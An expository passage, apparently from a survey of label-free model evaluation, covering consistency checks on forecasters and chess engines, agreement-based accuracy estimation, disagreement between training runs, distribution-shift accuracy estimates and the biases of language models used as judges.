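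This method needs no relation between inputs, because all the systems receive the same one. The tester can therefore change an image so much that its correct answer changes too. But the tester needs at least two systems, and a disagreement does not show which one is wrong. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) lists this difficulty among the method's main problems. If model A answers "eczema" and model B "psoriasis", at least one is wrong, provided the photograph has a single correct diagnosis. When Pei and colleagues needed labels for retraining, they used the majority answer.

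Differential testing also misses any mistake that all the systems share. Pei and colleagues considered such mistakes unlikely because developers mostly build and train their networks independently, but later evidence from language models goes against that expectation.

### A certain gain

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its negation. A trader sells the forecaster one bet on each at those prices, and a winning bet pays 1. The trader receives 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Exactly one bet wins, so the trader pays out 1 and keeps 0.1 whatever happens. If the prices added up to 0.9, the trader would buy both bets instead and again gain 0.1.

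The discrepancy also sets a minimum for the forecaster's errors. If the correct probability of the event is p, and the forecaster gives a to the event and b to its negation, then

|a − p| + |b − (1 − p)| ≥ |a + b − 1|.

With forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5, the two errors add up to at least 0.1, so at least one forecast is off by 0.05 or more. This is true for every possible p, so the tester does not need to know p.

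A forecaster who gives 0.9 and 0.1 passes the check, because the right-hand side is zero. But if the correct probability is 0.1, both forecasts are off by 0.8. The inconsistent forecaster would be off by 0.5 and 0.4, and so would be closer to the truth on both questions despite failing the check.

### Models that people cannot check

Chess programs play better than any human, so people cannot reliably judge a program's evaluation of a single position, but they can still recognise two positions that must have the same value. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They used four relations between such positions and counted how often the two ratings differed by more than a given amount.

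| Change that should preserve the rating | Positions | Differ by more than 0.05 | Differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a move that allowed White to force checkmate. After that move, its estimate fell to 0 percent.

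Leela is a strong player despite its failures, and Fluri and colleagues note that consistency need not follow the usual measures of performance. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The failure rate also depends on how the tester picks positions. When Fluri and colleagues replaced random positions with ones evolved to produce large discrepancies, differences above 0.75 became nine times as common (0.09 instead of 0.01 percent), while differences above 0.05 became rarer (8.9 instead of 15.0 percent). Two models' failure rates are therefore comparable only if the tester chose the inputs in the same way.

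They also tested OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 questions about the future. Each relation had its own violation score from 0 to 1, and they called a violation strong if its score exceeded 0.2.

| Relation | Violation score | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | distance of the sum from 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
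| Paraphrases get the same probability | largest gap between paraphrases | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move in one direction over the years | (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between year and forecast | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | square root of the gap between the two sides | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation in the models' output explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in a repeat of the paraphrase test. GPT-4 improved least on Bayes' rule, and Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex checks may keep exposing faults as models get better. But the rows are not directly comparable. Because of the square root, a gap of 0.04 between the two sides of Bayes' rule counts as a strong violation, whereas the negation check allows a gap of 0.2.

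Their third task was legal decisions, where people may disagree about the correct outcome of a case but still agree on how the outcomes of two cases should compare. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, with ten altered versions of each. For 78 suspects (5 percent), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. A model that refused bail to everyone would have had no inconsistencies of this kind.

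### Does consistency predict forecasting accuracy?

Forecasts are a useful test because the correct answers eventually become known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) compared the consistency of models' forecasts with their later accuracy, using 242 questions from prediction markets and 1,000 generated from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. The study tested eight language models, with and without written reasoning, on ten relations that consistent forecasts should satisfy.

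They measured violations by a trader's guaranteed profit, but in a market where prices move as the trader bets. Moving the price of an event from p to q earns log(q/p) if the event happens and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not. With prices of 0.6 and 0.5, the trader's best choice is to move them to about 0.55 and 0.45, which earns 0.01 either way. For an event with probability a and a negation with probability b, the guaranteed profit is

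V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that is 0.1 away from 1, but V is about 0.06, nearly six times as large. The first forecast implies an 11 percent chance of the negation, and the second gives it 1 percent, which is a much bigger disagreement in terms of odds. Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if V was at least 0.01. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58 percent of the negation checks on the market questions. They used a second measure, based on how far a set of forecasts lies from what random sampling would produce.

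They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) defines as (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Scores are comparable only on the same questions, because it is easier to score well on rare events. If events happen 5 percent of the time, a forecaster who always answers 5 percent averages 0.0475 without any skill at telling which ones will happen.

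The table shows how strongly the average profit V for each check correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Predictor | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of two conditional probabilities | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
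| "A or B" within its possible range | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 0.55 | 0.38 |

In the conditional check, the probability of P times the probability of Q given P must equal the probability of both. If a bill has a 50 percent chance of passing parliament and a 40 percent chance of becoming law if it passes, the forecast for both should be 20 percent. This check predicted accuracy much better than the general knowledge test did, but the ten checks combined did so only slightly better than that test. With the second measure, the correlations for the combined checks were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66.

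The checks may differ because those that an uninformative forecaster can pass contain less information about skill. A forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question passes seven of the ten checks, including negation and paraphrase, but fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. On the news questions, the three checks that this forecaster fails were the three whose average profit correlated most strongly with the Brier score.

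Even the correlation of 0.92 has limited uses. It comes from a small group of forecasters and was the highest of many correlations, though the conditional check also correlated strongly on the other dataset. The check helps to rank forecasters but doesn't show which of their forecasts are wrong. All the questions resolved within a few months, so Paleka and colleagues are extrapolating when they propose the same method for long-range forecasts. They published 3,000 checks on questions that run until 2028, so this proposal can be tested as those questions resolve.

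Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a forecaster more consistent also makes it more accurate. They asked GPT-4o mini related questions and replaced its answers with the trader's consistent prices. The model became more consistent on the relations they had corrected, but not reliably on others, and its Brier score did not reliably improve. Fluri and colleagues had a similar result when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, while paraphrase violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent. That rise is about five questions out of 104, so it is weak evidence of harm, but there was clearly no general improvement in consistency.

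*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports more success. Its method lowered the Brier score from 0.1517 to between 0.1369 and 0.1385 in three training runs with different seeds. On negated questions the score fell by 20 percent, about twice as much. A consistent forecaster has the same Brier score on a question and its negation, so the larger drop would be expected if the original forecaster did worse on negated questions. These figures compare the complete method with its starting point, so they do not isolate the effect of consistency.

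### Consistent and wrong

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how many errors a consistency check misses. They took 200 questions from each of four financial datasets. Three contain multiple-choice questions from professional exams, and the fourth, FinQA, requires free-form calculations from financial tables. Language models other than the two being tested changed each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text, and wrote three variants for each kind of change. The two tested models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, then answered the original questions and the variants. An observation was one question under one kind of change, and there were 23,170 in all.

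For multiple-choice questions, the consistency score was

1 − H / log n,

where n is the number of answers and H is their entropy, which is zero if all the answers match and log n if all differ. Zhang and colleagues called an observation consistent if it scored at least 0.8, and correct if the model's answer matched the official one.

| Consistency | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
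| 0.8 or above | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Of the 2,014 errors, 1,213 (60 percent) were in the consistent group, so someone who trusted every consistent answer would have accepted most of the models' mistakes. But the same table shows that consistent answers were less likely to be wrong. The odds of error were 801 to 1,577 for inconsistent answers and 1,213 to 19,579 for consistent ones, a ratio of 8.2. Nearly 90 percent of all observations were consistent, so if consistency had been unrelated to correctness, the consistent group would have contained about 90 percent of the errors instead of 60 percent.

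Keeping only the consistent answers would have lowered the error rate from 8.7 to 5.8 percent. Having an expert review the inconsistent answers, a tenth of the total, would have caught 40 percent of the errors. Both gains are worthwhile, but the remaining answers would still not be safe to accept without review.

Zhang and colleagues also report that in 77.7 percent of the consistent errors, the model gave an identical wrong answer to every variant, which they see as evidence of fixed mistakes that further sampling would not remove. The figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because it seems to be the share of multiple-choice questions among the consistent errors, with no free-form answers counted as identical. With four answers, the score can only be 1, 0.59, 0.5, 0.25 or 0, so a multiple-choice observation reaches 0.8 only if all four match. The 942 consistent errors with identical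 answers equal the number of consistent errors on the three multiple-choice datasets, and the other 271 equal the number from FinQA.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowered the share of observations that were consistent and wrong only from 7.2 to 5.05 percent, with little change above 0.6. The same arithmetic explains much of this result, because answers to multiple-choice questions cannot score between 0.59 and 1. The 942 repeated errors are still real, and no stricter threshold could have removed them.

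Comparing the two models did not solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues calculated that independent models would share about 45 errors on the 4,264 items common to both. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 items, 3.54 times the expected number. However, the expected number appears to include all errors, not just consistent ones, and the models shared 282 errors in total, about six times as many as expected. Some questions are harder than others, which produces shared errors even without a common misconception. The cause makes little difference to a tester, because a second model that fails on the same hard questions can expose the first model's errors only where their wrong answers differ.

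The 23,170 observations come from only 800 questions, so one difficult question can contribute many errors, and the results are less certain than they would be with 23,170 independent observations. They also varied between datasets, with consistent errors making up 48 percent of all errors on the easiest exam and 83 percent on FinQA. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring this share on a small labelled sample before relying on consistency in a new field. The clinic could do so with its 800 agreed photographs, although the 9,000 unlabelled ones may be harder.

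Inconsistency can be a much better warning in other settings. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev*, studied language models that return a probability instead of text. They asked the models whether a response contained invented content, and then the reverse, whether it was factual. In 91 percent of random pairs of one wrong and one right decision, the gap between the two answers was larger for the wrong decision. Many of the gaps were close to outright contradictions, where one of the two answers has to be wrong.

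More repetition does not necessarily make agreement more convincing. Marcu, Costea and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time body pose non-verbal communication with a consistency-based reliability measure*, derive a limit for a system that recognises what a person's gestures mean. The system predicts the person's next movements, classifies its own prediction and repeats. If it gives the same label n times in a row, the probability that the label is correct is

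1 / (1 + r⁻ⁿ + 1/(rg)).

Here r is how strongly the classifier favours the correct label over the most likely wrong one, and g is how strongly the predicted movements favour the correct class. If both are 2, the probability rises from 57 percent after one step to its maximum of 80 percent after ten. If both are 1.1, it never exceeds 55 percent. The proof assumes that only one wrong label matters, that the steps are independent given the true situation, and that r and g are greater than 1. A language model that has learned a misconception would not meet the last condition, because it favours the wrong answer from the start.

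### Models that check their own work

Many automated systems have a language model review what it has just written. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether models judge their own output to meet the request. They asked each model to produce something with a stated property, such as an example of a concept, and then to judge whether its output had that property. In one test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a soccer stadium's six-yard line as an example with several listed attributes, then answered that it did not have all of them. The study covered ten models, 491 concepts and 3,951 tests.

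Some tests are easier to pass by guessing than others, so Mancoridis and Hitzig rescaled each agreement rate C using the rate c expected by chance:

(C − c) / (1 − c).

A score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Models averaged 0.89 when judging a single example of a concept but 0.60 when judging a list of examples. These scores don't depend on whether the model understands the concept correctly. A model that misunderstands a disease can produce a wrong example and then approve it for the same reason.

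To test whether more consistent models are more reliable, Mancoridis and Hitzig used a collection of language models' medical mistakes, each confirmed by physicians. For 440 pairs of model and concept, they measured how often the model repeated the mistakes linked to that concept. At equal accuracy on a medical exam, a 0.1 increase in self-consistency was associated with about 12 percent higher odds of repeating a mistake. They call this the consistency dilemma, because developers want models whose reviews agree with their first drafts.

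The association comes from differences between only ten models. Allowing for that weakened the statistical evidence from p < 0.000001 to p = 0.036. Within a single model, self-consistency on a concept did not predict how often the model repeated mistakes about it (p = 0.66). The association also depended heavily on one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorses it. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads would score well on such a test, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency.

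The medical result is compatible with the financial study because the two compare different things. The financial study found that a model's inconsistent answers were more often wrong than its consistent ones, while the medical result concerns differences between models. Among forecasters, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, so comparisons between models can also point in opposite directions, depending on the task and the check. A developer choosing between two models cannot tell from their consistency scores alone which one makes fewer mistakes, and needs at least some labelled cases from the task to find out.

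## Can accuracy be estimated from how often models agree?

How often models agree can show how accurate they are, but only under an assumption about how their errors are related. If three models answer yes-or-no questions and make errors independently, their rates of agreement determine each model's accuracy without labeled answers. But models often share errors, and the same calculation then gives wrong accuracies with no indication that they are wrong. Other methods rely on different assumptions, which fail in different circumstances.

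### Error rates without an answer key

The idea predates modern machine learning. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating each observer's error rates from patient records, even when the patient's true response is unavailable.

It alternates between two steps, as Toloka's documentation for its Crowd-Kit software explains. The first step takes the raters' error rates as given and calculates how likely each label is for each item. If three raters answer y₁, y₂ and y₃, then

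P(true label is c) ∝ p(c) × e₁(y₁, c) × e₂(y₂, c) × e₃(y₃, c),

where p(c) is the share of items with label c, and e₁(y₁, c) is the probability that rater 1 answers y₁ when the true label is c. The second step takes these label probabilities as given and recalculates the error rates. The software repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

Suppose three raters decide from a photograph whether a patient needs to see a doctor. They are right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time, and both answers are equally common. If the first says yes and the others say no, the odds in favour of yes are

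(0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.3/0.7) = 0.96,

or a probability of 49 percent. A majority vote would return a plain "no", but here the best rater almost outweighs the other two. In the second step, this photograph counts as 0.51 of an error for the first rater and 0.49 of an error for each of the others.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if, once the true label is fixed, one rater's answer gives no information about another's. Estimating accuracy this way relies on that assumption instead of on labels.

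### Three models and three agreement rates

For yes-or-no questions, a version of this calculation can be done by hand. Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of two models, and a₁₂ the share of questions on which they agree. With only two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

which can be rearranged as

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

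The clinic's models A and B would give one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough. A third model adds one unknown and two equations. Multiplying the equations for the two pairs that include model 1, and dividing by the equation for the remaining pair, gives

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of questions, models 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and models 2 and 3 on 62 percent. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 or −0.8, and p₁ is 0.9 or 0.1. The same steps give 0.8 or 0.2 for model 2 and 0.7 or 0.3 for model 3. Three models with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree just as often as three with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the tester also has to assume that the models do better than chance.

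The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the agreement rates. With 500 photographs, an agreement rate of 62 percent has a standard error of about two points. If the tester measured 60 percent instead of 62, the estimate for model 1 would rise from 0.90 to 0.94.

### Shared errors

Now suppose models 1 and 2 are both wrong on 7 percent of questions, instead of the 2 percent that independence implies, while their accuracies stay the same. They must then also be both right 5 points more often, so their agreement rises from 74 to 84 percent. In general, if γ is the amount by which the share of questions that both get right exceeds p₁p₂, then

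2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) + 4γ.

A tester who still assumes γ = 0 would calculate accuracies of about 0.98, 0.86 and 0.67 for models 1, 2 and 3, whose true accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The estimated error rate of model 1 is about 2 percent, while its true error rate is 10 percent. Model 3 looks worse than it is because it does not share the others' mistakes.

A γ of 0.05 is not extreme, because a few photographs that are hard for every model are enough to produce it. In the clinic example, A is right on 90 percent of the 800 agreed photographs and B on 86 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be right on about 619. They are both right on 660, which gives γ = 0.05. The two real models that Zhang and colleagues tested on financial questions also shared errors.

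With three models, the equations nearly always have a solution, so they rarely reveal that the assumption is false. A fourth model helps, because there are then six agreement rates and only four accuracies. If cᵢⱼ stands for 2aᵢⱼ − 1, independence requires

c₁₂c₃₄ = c₁₃c₂₄ = c₁₄c₂₃.

Models can pass this test and still share errors. Suppose they all learned from a textbook that is wrong on 10 percent of questions, and each model departs from the textbook independently. The formula then recovers how often each model agrees with the textbook. If those rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the first three models, their true accuracies are 0.82, 0.74 and 0.66. Adding more models trained on the same textbook would not reveal these shared errors.

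### Disagreement between two training runs

A developer with only one training procedure can produce a second model by changing the random seed. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of test items on which two such models disagree, the churn described earlier, is often close to their error rate. This doesn't follow from the definitions, since two models that are each wrong on 34 percent of items could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 68 percent of them.

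They trained ResNet18 networks on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over 100 models in each condition:

| What differed between the models | Error rate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

When the models were trained on the same images, disagreement underestimated the error rate by about three percentage points. Across a range of settings, such as network width and batch size, the error rate of such models was typically between 1 and 1.3 times their disagreement rate. Disagreement usually explained more than 85 percent of the variation in error overall. Networks trained with data augmentation and those trained without it formed two groups, and within either group disagreement explained only about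 70 percent. Disagreement is therefore less useful for choosing between similar training procedures than the overall figure suggests.

Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement equals error, on average over runs, if the runs are calibrated as a group, which is also the condition Jordan used to predict variation between runs. Consider the photographs that 70 percent of runs label "mole" and 30 percent label "melanoma". Two randomly chosen runs disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 percent of them. Group calibration means that 70 percent of these photographs really are moles. A single run is wrong on 30 percent of the moles and 70 percent of the melanomas, so its error rate is

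0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42 percent.

If only half of the photographs were moles, the error rate would be 50 percent, but disagreement would stay at 42 percent. The estimate assumes calibration instead of using labels, but checking calibration requires labels for the same kind of data. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the argument circular for this reason, and point out that anyone with the labels might as well compute the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but think developers may be able to assume calibration when the test data resemble the training data.

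Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, even among ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. It was worse still on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source. Disagreement therefore has the least support as an estimate of error when it is high, which is when a tester most needs a warning. But the gap between error and disagreement did not keep growing in the same way, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. The relationship seems more dependable than the proof can explain.

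Disagreement does not always match the error rate, however. The ResNet-50 networks that Zhuang and colleagues trained on ImageNet were wrong on 23.4 percent of test images, but two of them disagreed on only 14.9 percent when the random choices in training varied. A developer who used disagreement to estimate the networks' error rate would have underestimated it by more than eight percentage points. One possible reason is that Jiang and colleagues studied networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly, which large networks trained on ImageNet often do not.

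The method can also fail when the kind of image changes. Jiang and colleagues trained each network on photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches and tested it on the other three kinds. For networks first trained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to error in nine of the twelve combinations. The exceptions were training on photographs and testing on cartoons, training on photographs and testing on sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs.

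### Agreement-on-the-line

For data from a new source, a tester can use labels from the old source to correct the estimate. Earlier research had shown that for many pairs of datasets, models' accuracies on the new data follow a straight line when plotted against their accuracies on the old data, after a transformation of both. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree often follow nearly the same line:

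Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = s × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on old data) + b,

Φ⁻¹(agreement on new data) = s × Φ⁻¹(agreement on old data) + b.

Φ⁻¹, the function also used in the certified radius, converts a share into a position on a bell curve. The second equation needs no labels for the new data, so the tester can estimate s and b from many pairs of models. The tester then puts these values and each model's accuracy on the old data into the first equation to estimate its accuracy on the new data. This assumes that accuracy and agreement follow the same line.

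Baek and colleagues tested this on more than 20 datasets with hundreds of networks. For CIFAR-10.1, a new collection of images made to resemble CIFAR-10, the agreement line has s = 0.857 and b = −0.205. For a model with 90 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, this line predicts 81.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, close to the 80.6 percent given by the actual accuracy line.

They recommend checking first whether the agreement rates lie on a straight line. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, neither the agreement rates nor the accuracies did, so the check would have warned the tester. But the check can also pass when the estimate is wrong, because the agreement rates and the accuracies can lie on different straight lines. On CIFAR-10.2, another imitation of CIFAR-10, both sets were almost perfectly straight, but for a model with 90 percent accuracy on the old images, the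 agreement line predicts 80.2 percent accuracy on the new ones and the accuracy line predicts 75.7 percent.

This simple version cannot show that one model is more robust than another. It applies the same rising line to every model, so a model that was more accurate on the old data always gets a higher predicted accuracy on the new data, and every model's effective robustness is estimated as zero. Baek and colleagues' second version can rank the models differently because it also uses each model's own agreement with the others on the new data. It needs at least three models, but these can be copies of one network saved at different points during training. With such copies, its estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points on ImageNetV2, a similar imitation of ImageNet.

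### Average thresholded confidence

Other methods need only one model, as long as it gives a confidence with each answer. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed one such method, average thresholded confidence, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. On labelled data from the old source, the tester finds a threshold t such that the share of answers with confidence below t equals the model's error rate. The estimated error rate on the new data is the share of answers there with confidence below t.

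Model A is wrong on 80 of the 800 agreed photographs, so the clinic would set t just above the confidence of A's 80 least confident answers. If 25 percent of A's answers on photographs from another clinic fall below t, its estimated accuracy there is 75 percent. Only the number of answers below t matters, so they need not be the wrong ones. The method doesn't require the confidences to be calibrated. It assumes that if the share of answers below t matches the error rate on the old data, it also does so on the new data.

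Baek and colleagues compared the methods on the same networks. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. The first column is for the second version of their method.

| New data | Agreement-on-the-line | Average thresholded confidence | Disagreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
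| Satellite images (fMoW) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

Garg and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, a small language model, on Amazon reviews. Average thresholded confidence was off by 1.6 points and disagreement by 17.9. The hardest cases were classes made up of types the model had not seen in training, such as when a classifier that learned "dog" from some breeds has to recognise others. In these cases, average thresholded confidence was off by 6.6 to 18.3 points, depending on the dataset, and disagreement by 20.6 to 29.6.

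Both papers found their own method best overall, and both mainly tested older image classifiers. An error of one or two points would be small enough for many purposes, but the clinic could not tell in advance whether its case was like CIFAR-10.1 or like the unfamiliar types. If a new skin condition looks just like eczema, A may label it eczema with high confidence, and A's estimated accuracy would not fall.

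### Why every method needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy correctly for every kind of change in the data. Suppose a classifier answers "eczema" whenever the skin in a photograph is red, and "no eczema" otherwise. Of 1,000 patients at the old clinic, 500 have eczema, and 450 of them have red skin. Of the 500 without eczema, 150 have red skin and 350 don't. The classifier is therefore right about 450 + 350 = 800 patients.

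At a new clinic, 780 of 1,000 patients have red skin, and nobody has diagnosed them. At least two explanations fit:

- Eczema may be more common there. If 800 patients have it and each disease looks the same as before, 720 of them and 60 of the other 200 have red skin, which makes 780. The classifier is right on 720 + 140 = 860 patients.
- Red skin of every kind may be more common, while the chance that a red patient has eczema stays at 75 percent and the chance that a patient without red skin has it stays at 12.5 percent. The classifier is then right on about 778 patients.

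The photographs and the classifier's answers are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them can distinguish an accuracy of 86 percent from one of 78 percent. More photographs would not help. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to know what changed between the clinics or diagnose some of the new patients.

The proof also shows that estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is as hard as finding the best possible classifier. A tester with a method that always worked could change a classifier's answer for one kind of photograph and see whether its estimated accuracy rose or fell. This would reveal the more common correct answer for that kind, and repeating it for every kind would produce the best possible classifier. The practical methods avoid this difficulty by working only for some classifiers and some changes in the data.

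### What the answers alone can rule out

Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel, who had worked on the algebra of independent errors, developed an approach that does not assume independence. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) turns the algebra into a logic for working out which results are possible given the observed answers.

The three models with agreement rates of 74, 66 and 62 percent show how much this can establish. On every yes-or-no question, either all three agree or exactly two do. The three rates add up to 202 percent, which is possible only if all three agree on 51 percent of questions and two agree on the other 49 percent. At most three answers are right in the first case and two in the second, so the average accuracy of the models cannot exceed

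(3 × 0.51 + 2 × 0.49) / 3 = 83.7 percent.

If the clinic required each model to be at least 85 percent accurate, it would know that at least one fails, whatever the correct answers are. This assumes only that each question has one correct answer. But the lower limit on the average accuracy is 16.3 percent, and model 1 could have any accuracy from 0 to 100 percent. The true average of 80 percent is within the limits, but they are too wide to identify it.

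*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) applies the approach to graders, including GPT-4. It considers how many times each label might occur in the unknown answer key, and uses the graders' disagreements to detect that at least one of them falls below 50 percent accuracy. A simple case shows how this can work. Suppose one grader marks 90 of 100 answers as good and another marks 10 as good, and each is supposed to be right on at least half of the good answers and half of the bad ones. Let G be the unknown number of good answers. The first grader can have marked at most all G good answers and half of the bad ones as good, so

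90 ≤ G + (100 − G)/2,

and G must be at least 80. The second must have marked at least half of the good answers as good, so G/2 ≤ 10, and G can be at most 20. No answer key satisfies both conditions, so at least one grader fails the requirement.

Such an alarm gives no false positives when its conditions hold, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the graders are accurate. Two copies of the same bad grader never trigger it, because they agree on everything.

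### Language models as judges

Developers now often have one language model, the judge, grade the answers of others. This avoids the cost of human grading, but shared errors are again a problem. Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions with 80 percent accuracy and accepts another model's answer only if it matches its own. Models that are also 80 percent accurate should all get the same score, but their scores depend on how much they share the judge's errors. Such a model would score 68 percent if its errors were independent of the judge's, 78 percent if γ = 0.05, and 100 percent if it were a copy of the judge.

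Shared errors alone could therefore make a judge favour models similar to itself. Preferences about style can add to this bias. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that judges tend to prefer longer answers, the answer they see first, and answers they wrote themselves. Swapping the order of the answers deals with the preference for the first answer but not with the other two.

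Direct evidence also indicates that judges are least reliable where developers most need them. In a study by Krumdick and colleagues, described in the financial study by Zhang and colleagues, experts marked 1,200 model responses to business and finance questions. Judges without a reference answer agreed with the experts mainly on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves.

High agreement between a judge and people can be misleading too. If both accept 90 percent of answers, they would agree on 82 percent by chance. Rescaling an observed agreement of 88 percent for chance, as Mancoridis and Hitzig did with consistency, gives only (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

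Using several judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If three judges are each 80 percent accurate on yes-or-no questions, their majority vote is 89.6 percent accurate when their errors are independent, but only 80 percent accurate when they all make the same errors.

A small labelled sample can correct a judge's average score without any assumption about its errors. Suppose a judge accepts 80 percent of 10,000 answers. People grade a random 200 of them and accept 70 percent, while the judge accepts 78 percent of the same 200. The judge's acceptance rate is about 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 72 percent. If the judge and the people differ on 14 percent of the sample, the standard error is about 2.6 points, compared with 3.2 for the 200 human grades alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 300 human grades. The gain is modest because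 this judge often differs from people.

The correction requires a random sample and treats the human grades as ground truth, which is a problem if qualified people disagree. The developer should also repeat the correction for each model being compared, since the judge's errors may favor one model over another.

Human checks are often not random, because people tend to review fluent or important answers. Zhang, Ding and colleagues designed a method for this situation that starts with pairs of answers where a person has confirmed which is better. A pretrained model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the difference between the two lists gives a direction from worse to better. The method then matches a chosen share of the judge's other verdicts to the confirmed directions and reverses those that match poorly. The researchers report that this brings the judge's verdicts closer to human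 preferences.

Instead of using more labels, the method assumes that real improvements point in similar directions and that mistaken preferences point elsewhere. If a judge and the people who checked it both favour a confident tone, for example, the method would preserve that bias. The proof that the method matches only correct verdicts also requires m to be no larger than the share of correct verdicts, but if m is too small, the method reverses correct verdicts. Suppose the judge is right on 80 percent of pairs and the matching works perfectly. With m at 80 percent, the method corrects every mistake. At 60 percent it reverses as many correct verdicts as wrong ones and gains nothing, and at 50 percent it lowers the judge's accuracy to 70 percent. To choose m well, a developer needs to know how often the judge is right, which people can estimate by grading a random sample of its verdicts.

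## Can a model's confidence and explanations be scored for trustworthiness?

Testers can score how trustworthy a model's confidence is, but nearly every method needs correct answers for either the test items or earlier examples. Explanations are harder to score because usually nobody knows why the model gave its answer, even when a biopsy has established the correct diagnosis.

### Expected calibration error

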